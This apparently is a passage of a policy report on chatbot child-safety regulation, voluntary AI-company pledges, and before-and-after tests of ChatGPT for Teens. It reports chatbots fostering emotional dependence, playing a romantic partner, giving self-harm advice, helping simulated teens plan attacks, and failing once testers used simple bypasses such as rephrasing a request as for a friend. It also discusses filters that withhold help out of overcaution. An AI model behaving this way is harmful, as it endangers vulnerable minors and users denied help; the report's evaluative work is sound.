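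Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition and the only real question is who is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organization FIRE, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory." FIRE also supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), stressing that people use AI to communicate and to find information. The worry is serious, because if chatbot output had no protection at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor.

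Even if chatbot output is speech, some rules about it would survive in court. Fraud and false advertising consist of words, and so did the misleading advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt. A ban on a chatbot telling a child that it is a licensed therapist has a good chance of being upheld because it resembles fraud law.

Other content rules look more vulnerable. Courts normally uphold a law that singles out protected speech for its content only if the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Protecting children is such an interest, but in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Levy reports that New York's law prohibits companion chatbots from flattering minors. People can legally flatter teenagers, so New York may have to show that a chatbot's flattery is more dangerous and that a narrower rule would not be enough.

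Goldman also argued that the First Amendment rules out mandatory age checks online. That is no longer true in every case, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.

### When caution withholds help

Rules can also harm users by making providers too careful. Suppose 1,000 people in distress start conversations with a chatbot, which would help 300 of them, seriously harm 5 and make no difference to the rest. A filter that ended every such conversation would prevent the 5 injuries but also withhold help from the 300. Whether the filter is justified depends on how much the help is worth. But a provider that must pay for the injuries, and earns almost nothing extra from helping people, will tend to use the filter either way.

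Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help people with mental health problems. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent, a significantly larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. But people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, which can exaggerate a treatment's benefit. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in. The trial is therefore good evidence for supervised chatbots designed for treatment, but weaker evidence for general chatbots that teenagers use alone.

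A survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, comes closer to ordinary use (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*). Thirty of them, or 3 percent, credited the chatbot with stopping them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and it could not include anyone who had died or had quit the app in distress. Still, 30 such accounts are hard to dismiss, and a law that drove companion chatbots off the market would put people like these at risk.

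Legislators can reduce the danger by writing rules that do not give companies a reason to make their chatbots refuse to talk. SB 243, for example, requires crisis referrals but does not require the chatbot to end the conversation afterward. Leaving the matter to courts would not remove the problem, because lawsuits can also lead providers to withdraw services, as Character.AI did when it ended open-ended chat for minors.

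### Costs for small companies

A safety audit costs roughly the same whether a chatbot has many users or few. If assessments, audits and legal advice came to $500,000 a year, a provider with 100 million users would pay half a cent per user, while a startup with 50,000 users would pay $10 per user, which could be more than it earns. These figures are invented, but they show the reasoning behind the American Innovators Network's complaint about California's rules.

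Penalties can also fall harder on small companies. The April 2026 version of AB 2023, the Assembly counterpart of Adam's Law, allowed fines of up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation. A single mistake affecting 1,000 children could therefore cost $5 million, enough to close a small company. If startups leave the market, the largest providers will face less competition, including from companies that might have built safer chatbots.

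Legislators could exempt small companies or simplify their audits. A complete exemption would be risky, since Character.AI was a startup and a small company's chatbot can harm a child as much as a large one's. It would make more sense to vary the paperwork with the number of users and keep the basic duties the same for every company.

Liability might also favor large companies. Conway let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI, including technology and specialized computing services. Eric Goldman's blog warns that if a company can be strictly liable for whatever others build with its model, it may stop letting others use the model. Startups that cannot afford to train their own models would then have nothing to build on.

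### Fifty states and the federal push

Providers also object to following a different law in every state. California requires risk assessments and independent audits, while New York will ban particular features starting January 1, 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that other states could copy either approach when their legislatures meet again next year.

Two state laws conflict only when obeying one means breaking the other. A provider can conduct California's audits and remove New York's prohibited features, although it will pay more to do both. But the April version of AB 2023 would have required chatbots to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours by default. If another state required providers to keep those conversations for auditors, a company could comply with both laws only by running separate versions of its product.

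Congress could settle the matter by passing a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding and called for a proposed federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety.

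An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Meanwhile, states have continued to legislate. Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. At the end of that month, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington to endorse industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In late October, when New York enacted its ban, Levy reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

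Preemption without federal protections would leave users with company policies and whatever lawsuits Congress still allowed. It might not give providers uniform rules either, because product liability is mostly state law. Conway applied Florida's in *Garcia*, and the Raines rely on California's. Unless Congress also overrode those claims, courts could still find the same chatbot defective in one state and acceptable in another.

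## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Company policies can protect users only if companies follow them. Researchers have checked some of the promises AI companies have made since 2023, and many companies have done only part of what they promised. However, the evidence is stronger on what companies publish than on how they treat users.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' original wording, using evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed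 on 363 of the 480 scores (76 percent). All four researchers then discussed the rest and settled on a score for each.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple came last with 4 (13 percent), although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The weakest area was the security of model weights, as the numbers inside a trained model are called. Someone who stole them could run the model without the provider's filters. Companies averaged 17 percent here, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (A chart in the same paper puts the average at 23 percent, because it gives the software company Palantir full marks for security where the text gives it none.)

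The overall average somewhat overstates the companies' performance. Four of the indicators concern ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, and half the companies did not make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave those companies full marks by default. Without these four indicators, the average falls to 47 percent.

Stolen weights are a serious danger, but they have little to do with how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager. The indicators closest to ordinary users produced very uneven results:

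| What companies promised | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Report the model's limitations | 12 |
| Protect children | 11 |
| Advance privacy | 10 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps market the model, but only five reported safety evaluations. OpenAI scored high overall but got no credit for reporting its model's limitations or for empowering its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse and harm to users. To get credit for the team, a company had to identify it and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, did so.

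The 11 points for protecting children are less reassuring than they look. The commitment only listed "protecting children" among general aims, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company acted against that aim elsewhere. Adobe earned its point by detecting known images of child sexual abuse. Meta earned one for working with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This work is valuable, but a company could do all of it without checking how its chatbot responds to a suicidal 14-year-old.

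### What the scores can and cannot show

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might also have good reasons to keep its defenses against theft secret, so the 17 percent score for weight security is weak evidence of poor security.

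The scores for public reporting are more informative. If a determined researcher cannot find a company's account of its model's limitations, the company has not told the public about them. The same applies to rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which can hardly work if nobody knows about them. Eight companies scored zero in this category.

The scores can also be too generous, because a company can earn a point by describing a safeguard that works badly. Nor do they show whether signing the commitments changed anything. Salesforce, for example, got its child-protection point for taking part in a task force, based on a source from 2019, four years before the commitments existed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted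 the commitments better.

To measure the effect of signing the White House commitments, researchers would need to compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, ideally both before and after 2023. Nobody has done this, and it would be difficult because most of the leading American developers signed.

### Later pledges and scorecards

The next major pledge was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company would consider intolerable and how it would respond to them. The number of signatories later reached 20. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of February 2025. Nine months after that deadline, eight of the 20 had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*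 (2025). The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks and contain little about everyday conversations, but the missed deadline is still relevant because publishing a document is about the easiest promise a company can make.

Companies can weaken their frameworks after publishing them. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached such limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some had made pausing conditional on what their competitors did, which fits the race described earlier. A company that has withdrawn such a pledge may still choose to pause, but continuing would no longer break that pledge.

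The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. In the "Current Harms" category, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D-, and xAI and the French company Mistral an F. That category covers watermarking and military contracts as well as safety benchmarks and responses to major incidents, so a low grade does not necessarily mean a company's chatbot harms its users.

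There are other reasons to be careful with these grades. Seven reviewers assigned them, and each could decide how to weight the indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies like itself, which release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. These objections to the grades are fair, but they do much less to undermine the finding about pause pledges, since anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

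Scorecards may at least encourage companies to disclose more. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in December 2025. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index also answered. But neither the index nor the White House study has an indicator for the narrower promises chatbot providers have made to families, such as OpenAI's parental controls.

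For now, academics, campaigners and journalists do most of this checking, and governments have taken over little of it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were as of August 2026. Most had made good progress in setting up institutions but were weaker on verification and accountability. The report recommends that countries coordinate verification so that outsiders can check, compare and track safety commitments over time.

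### When the guideline is the problem

In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta rules that would themselves have harmed children if the company's chatbots had followed them. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carried the Reuters report, it allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It listed as acceptable a reply admiring the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, though it forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

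Other passages let the chatbots write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or produce false stories about living people as long as they included a disclaimer that the stories were untrue. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies," and said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualizes children. He admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version. The next day, US Senator Hawley complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots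 Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) that Meta had made "retractions only after this alarming content came to light" and told it to preserve its records for Congress.

Meta therefore had policies that prohibited this behavior and a working document that permitted some of it. An auditor who checked the chatbots only against the working document could have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children in their White House scoring, and they could not have caught the problem either, because they counted only what companies had deliberately published.

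The episode weakens the case for leaving guidelines to companies, because several departments and an ethicist reviewed and approved these rules. It also shows that publicity can work fast, since Meta dropped the worst passages within weeks of a reporter's questions. But Reuters first had to obtain an internal document, and outsiders could not see what replaced it.

### Lessons from the chemical industry

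Other industries have relied on voluntary codes for much longer, and some of them measure harm better than AI companies do. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry worsened during the 1980s, and in 1989 the industry's main US trade association created a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Members graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

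King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 US chemical facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size, making a given type of product, would normally emit. A facility's relative emissions were

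E − E\*,

where *E* is what it actually emitted and *E*\* is the estimate. If a plant that size would normally emit 100 units and this one emitted 130, it was 30 units dirtier than expected. This allowed King and Lenox to compare members with non-members fairly, even though members tended to be larger.

Members were dirtier than expected when the program began, and they did not improve faster than non-members afterward. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's unchanging characteristics. They therefore found no evidence that the program made members cleaner, though it would be too strong to say that it made things worse.

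The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at Responsible Care members after 1989 would probably have seen pollution falling and credited the program. Evidence that AI companies have improved since signing a pledge has the same weakness if nobody compares them with companies that didn't sign.

King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection. Membership made a careless company look much like a careful one, and could help a company argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. They also point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's reputation without solving the problem that damaged it. Chatbot providers have a similar reason to want a joint code, because a scandal at one company can make parents distrust all of them.

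The US nuclear power industry has had more success with self-regulation. Its association also set standards for members, but it could pass its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies and weaker competition, so the regulator's role may not fully explain the success.

King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the chemical industry responded to his study of Responsible Care by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members who fell short. Later research suggested that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King is describing the influence of his own work, and other things may have changed at the same time. Still, the early results do not mean that voluntary programs must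 fail.

### When promises hold

The earlier model of when a safeguard pays for itself also applies to promises. If *k* is the cost of keeping a promise, *p* the probability that outsiders notice a breach and *S* what the company would lose if caught, a company that cares only about money will keep the promise when

k < pS.

If a safeguard costs $2 million a year and being caught without it would cost $20 million, a 5 percent chance of discovery makes the expected loss only $1 million, so the company saves money by breaking its promise. If outside audits raised that chance to 25 percent, the expected loss would be $5 million, and keeping the promise would be cheaper. Because the model multiplies the chance of discovery, *p*, by the cost of being caught, *S*, little is achieved by strict audits that carry no consequences or by heavy fines for breaches nobody can detect.

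Precise wording makes a breach easier to detect. Outsiders could count how many Seoul signatories had published a framework, but they could not easily agree on whether a company was "protecting children." Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal, say what evidence would show it had been met, and require companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months. They also want commitments tailored to what each company does, since it makes little sense to ask a company that builds no models to protect model weights. But precise wording does not stop companies from weakening a promise that becomes too burdensome, as they did with their fairly specific pledges to pause.

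Threatening companies with punishment may not make them keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without being explicitly threatened with punishment. One possible reason is that a company that makes a promise to escape a threat has less reason to comply once the threat has passed, whereas regular inspections continue.

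Promises that politicians extract from chatbot providers by threatening a new law may be less reliable than ones that companies make on their own initiative while a regulator is already watching the whole industry. Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. If chatbot providers behave the same way, voluntary commitments will work worst at the companies whose users most need protection.

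A better promise about children might commit a provider to have an outside laboratory test its chatbot with simulated 13-year-olds in crisis before every major release, and to publish the full results by a stated date. Journalists could check whether the results were published, and the laboratory could say whether the provider had reported them accurately. If the provider misled parents about the results, a state attorney general might be able to sue under existing consumer-protection law. Unless the law required the provider to keep the promise, it could still withdraw it before its next release.

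## Whether failures return after a company's fix

Even when a company adds a safeguard it promised, the safeguard may not protect users, or may do so for only a few months. To find out, testers need to run the same test on the same kind of account before and after the company announces a fix, and score the replies the same way. Testing only afterward can show that a failure still happens, but not whether the fix made it rarer.

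If the test changes, a product can seem to get worse when it hasn't. By August 2025 Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. It raised the rating to "high risk" that October and to "unacceptable risk" a year later, but in the meantime it had added harder tests, including longer conversations about crises. Its latest assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), warns that the ratings do not directly measure how the product changed.

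Luck matters too, because a chatbot's replies are partly random. If the share of bad replies goes from p₁ to p₂ on a test of *n* prompts, luck becomes an unlikely explanation only when the change is larger than about

2 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

With 100 prompts, a fall from 30 percent to 25 percent is well within the margin of about 13 points.

### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

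On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of hidden instructions, filters and other features that ChatGPT turns on for users known or suspected to be 13 to 17. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already spent five weeks testing ChatGPT on teen accounts. It ran the same prompts again between August 25 and September 28, for a total of more than 4,000.

Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Testers then used an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent, and recorded what each reply offered. The last column below shows the result of the formula above, with each prompt treated as a separate trial.

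| Replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch | Change that luck could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 9 points |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% | 10 points |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% | 9 points |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | 7 points |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | 6 points |

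The institute's most quoted finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch. It had missed 23 percent before, so the product barely changed on this measure. The figure also does not count sending a teenager to a trusted adult, which 94 percent of replies did. However, an adult at home is not always a substitute for a hotline, as in the case of one of the institute's fictional teenagers, who lived with an abusive father.

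The fall in hotline referrals is better evidence that something got worse, mainly because it was so uneven. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63 percent to 3 percent on depression prompts, from 64 percent to 32 percent on psychosis prompts, and from 88 percent to 77 percent on suicide and self-harm prompts. On substance use prompts, it rose from 4 percent to 58 percent.

Replies became about half as long, which the institute mostly welcomed, but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 prompts included a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Only 13 percent included one afterward.

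Some protections held. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay both before and after the launch. It generally would not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound.

OpenAI had also said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship and similar subjects, and most replies were essentially the same as before. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me" in both rounds. This is the clearest case of a stated fix that changed very little. Some of the institute's other examples are weaker, since phrases like "I'm glad you told me" are ordinary courtesy and only debatably imply feelings.

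The homework reminders usually appeared but did little to stop ChatGPT from completing assignments. When a teenager asked for a finished assignment with the tutoring feature, Study mode, switched off, a reminder about the feature appeared 91 percent of the time. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80 percent of runs before the launch.

The institute acknowledges two weaknesses in the comparison. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not have caused the decline. The cause matters less to a teenager, who gets the worse reply either way. The institute also did not measure how often its scorers agreed with one another. This is a minor problem when scoring whether a reply names a hotline, which is easy to check, but a bigger one when judging whether a chatbot sounds like a friend.

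### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI can alert a parent with a linked account when it detects signs of serious danger in a teenager's chats. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says these alerts are rare and involve both software and trained reviewers. The institute wanted to know how bad a conversation had to get before OpenAI sent an alert.

Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent, and posed as four teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and each contained explicit disclosures, but the testers received no alerts.

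OpenAI objected that the alerts had not been switched on yet. It told the institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes its claim that "the bulk" of the testing may have finished too early. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, said "several" had passed the threshold and still produced no alert, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

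The institute should have published the exact number of eligible accounts. If 15 accounts had been eligible and none produced an alert, testers could be 95 percent confident that alerts go out in fewer than 18 percent of such conversations. With only five eligible accounts, the rate could be as high as 45 percent. Either rate would worry a parent, but a product that sends alerts in 45 percent of these conversations is quite different from one that sends them in fewer than 18 percent.

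The institute did receive four alerts across its broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. But those accounts had also had far longer to finish linking, which could also explain the alerts. To separate the two explanations, testers could link a new account, wait a day and then disclose a crisis. They could also try an account with months of homework questions and no earlier sign of distress. The institute suspects that a teenager with such an account would be no better protected, but it did not test this.

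Alerts may have become faster, but four alerts are too few to establish a trend. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two after the launch came within an hour.

OpenAI's objection also implies that a parent who links accounts on the evening they become worried would get no alerts for about three hours. OpenAI updated its help page to explain this only after the institute's tests. Alerts about eating disorders, which OpenAI had announced on August 18, did not begin until September 10.

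### OpenAI's other objections and the institute's funding

In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that, in its own, larger data, crisis hotlines appeared more often for users under 18 during the same period. Both sides could be right, because the total can rise while the safeguard gets worse if a chatbot shows more hotlines to people who don't need them and fewer to people who do. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. To answer the institute, OpenAI would have to show how often hotlines appear in conversations where a clinician would want one.

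OpenAI and the institute also disagree about what counts as a failure. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study mode. A teenager can leave Study mode by deleting "@study" from a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment in the institute's tests. OpenAI told Fried it designed the feature to be flexible. The institute concedes that OpenAI's help page describes the feature accurately, so the safeguard is weak but works as designed. The criticism that parents may expect a lock is still reasonable.

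The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates, and ABC News reports that OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media. Such funding would normally raise concerns about lenient reviews, but this one was harsh. Common Sense Media also campaigns for chatbot laws, which gives it a reason to find failures. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but says the company had no say over its findings. Readers can make some allowance for both pressures, but settling the dispute over alerts requires knowing how long each account had been linked, which neither side has published.

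### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, has tested ChatGPT repeatedly since 2025. Its results look like a series, but they are not all comparable:

| Date | What the Center tested | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o, with 60 prompts sent 20 times each | 638 of 1,200 (53%) |
| October 2025 | GPT-4o, with 120 prompts | 52 of 120 (43%) |
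| October 2025 | GPT-5, with 120 prompts | 63 of 120 (53%) |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT, with simulated child users | 41%, or 82% with simple bypasses |

The first result comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025). The Center got the 53 percent figure by sending prompts through OpenAI's programming interface, which gives software direct access to a model. It did not use a teenager's account, so the figure cannot measure how well account settings protect minors, though news stories often present it as what ChatGPT told 13-year-olds.

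The Center also registered three accounts as 13-year-olds and used the same 60 prompts in longer conversations. Forty-five of the prompts drew a harmful answer, compared with 36 through the programming interface, even though each was tried 20 times there. The Center suggests that ChatGPT's hidden instructions may make it more compliant than the model is without them. But in the account tests, the researchers could rephrase a refused request, for example by saying it was for a friend, which could explain the gap just as well.

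All 638 harmful replies must have been among the 720 that the 36 prompts produced. ChatGPT therefore gave a harmful answer to these prompts 89 percent of the time and never did so for the other 24 prompts. The failures were mostly predictable, so OpenAI could have used the published list to check a fix. But it could also have passed that check by correcting only its answers to those 36 prompts.

The Center labeled an answer "harmful" if it could lead to injury or unsafe behavior, and a second researcher checked the scoring. Some prompts asked for suicide methods, while others were close to what a teenager might look up on a health website. In the total, a harmful reply about hiding alcohol from a school counts the same as a suicide note.

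The October 2025 test is the closest the Center came to a before-and-after comparison, because it gave two models the same kind of test. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave 11 more harmful replies than GPT-4o. By the formula above, chance could explain a difference of up to about 15, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, but better evidence that it was not a great improvement. The difference in follow-ups is much clearer, since GPT-5 encouraged users to continue 99 percent of the time and GPT-4o did so 9 percent of the time.

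That 9 percent is a reason to be cautious about comparing the Center's reports. In August, at least 297 of GPT-4o's 1,200 replies, or 25 percent, had suggested a way to continue. GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies also differed by ten points between August and October. OpenAI may have updated the model, or the Center may have changed its prompts or scoring. Whatever the reason, the results for nominally the same model differed by about as much as the apparent improvement from 53 percent in August 2025 to 41 percent in November 2026.

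The 41 percent comes from a report called "Safety Not Found." Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) does not give the number of prompts or the scoring rules, and it gets the group's name slightly wrong. Without those details, the November figure is only weak evidence that harmful replies became less common after OpenAI's new protections, though it is good evidence that they continued. The Center also found that ChatGPT almost never alerted parents when a simulated child seemed to be in crisis. This agrees with the institute's result, although the linking delay could have affected the Center's finding as well.

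### Fixes that seem to have lasted

The best-supported success is ChatGPT's refusal to engage in sexual roleplay with teenagers. It continued to refuse in both rounds of the institute's testing, over eleven weeks in which OpenAI changed many other things. But the refusals were already working when the tests began, so the tests do not establish whether or when OpenAI had fixed an earlier failure.

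The evidence on explicit self-harm advice is mixed. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude handled explicit suicide and self-harm content better than before. In 2026 the institute found that ChatGPT generally refused such requests. But in November 2026 the Center reported that ChatGPT had recommended ways to self-harm and written a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. Different prompts, a broader definition of harm or more persistent testers could each explain the disagreement. The chatbots have probably improved on direct requests, but less reliably on disguised ones.

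There is much less evidence about other companies' chatbots. Between November and December 2025, the Center and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks and tested ten chatbots, including Meta AI, Gemini and Character.AI. Eight of the ten were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A single round of testing can't show whether any of these companies had fixed the problem before, or whether a later fix lasted, but the results could serve as a baseline if someone repeats the same 18 scenarios.

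### Why fixes lapse

A patch often misses other ways of making the same request, because a company usually learns of a failure from a particular conversation and then trains the model on similar examples or adjusts a filter to catch them. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT turned down a user who wanted to kiss it, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" it played the part of a partner. In the Center's tests, the rate of harmful replies doubled when researchers used simple bypasses.

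Persistence makes this worse. Suppose a fix blocks 90 percent of the possible wordings of a dangerous request, and a teenager tries seven of them. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

A fix that looks 90 percent effective when testers ask once would fail this teenager more than half the time.

Replacing the model can also undo a fix. The old model's safety training does not carry over to a newly trained one, so the company has to repeat it. Filters and hidden instructions may carry over, but the company adjusted them for the old model's behavior. The company may also set a different policy for the new model. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions," which aim to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. The Center found that GPT-5 answered some dangerous prompts that GPT-4o had refused, often with a warning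 beside the harmful content.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix tested this more broadly by running 726 prompts, written by professionals who try to make AI systems misbehave, on two generations of models from four companies. GPT-5 produced harmful replies more often than GPT-4o, according to Intelligibberish's *Newer AI Models Are Becoming Less Safe, Not More* (2026). The prompts were deliberate attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how either model treats a distressed teenager who asks plainly. An audit described in the next section examined ordinary distress and found that newer versions were less persistent after a user refused a referral.

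Improving one aspect of a chatbot's replies can worsen another. OpenAI may have trained or instructed ChatGPT to write shorter replies, and ChatGPT may have shortened them partly by dropping hotlines and safety questions. This would explain the institute's results, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. A company that measured only length and tone would have recorded an improvement without noticing that the safety content was missing.

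Companies also loosen safeguards on purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would relax restrictions it had introduced for mental health reasons, because they had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without mental health problems. Quinn quotes him saying that OpenAI now had new tools for the serious cases. If those tools don't work as well as the restrictions did, some of the old failures will return.

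Long conversations can weaken safeguards, as OpenAI has acknowledged, partly because the provider's hidden instructions become a smaller share of the text from which the model predicts its next reply. After 300 messages averaging 100 tokens each, instructions of 1,000 tokens make up only about 3 percent of that text. The model may still give them extra weight, but it also has a long record of its own earlier replies to imitate. If it has already gone along with a user's darker ideas, it is more likely to keep doing so. A filter that scores one message at a time can miss this gradual change. In November 2025, Common Sense Media was still asking companies to fix the problem.

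ChatGPT's break reminders seem to track the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps starting new chats could talk to it all evening without seeing one. The institute saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations with more than 150 messages. Testers who sent almost 400 prompts over three hours, spread across several chats, saw none.

Finally, a safeguard for minors does not protect a minor whom the company treats as an adult. The institute's testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, middle school and similar subjects. They eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but never switched them to the teen version. OpenAI says that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection while they wait. The test was too short to prove the institute's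 warning that such teenagers "may never" be moved, but a child could come to harm within a week.

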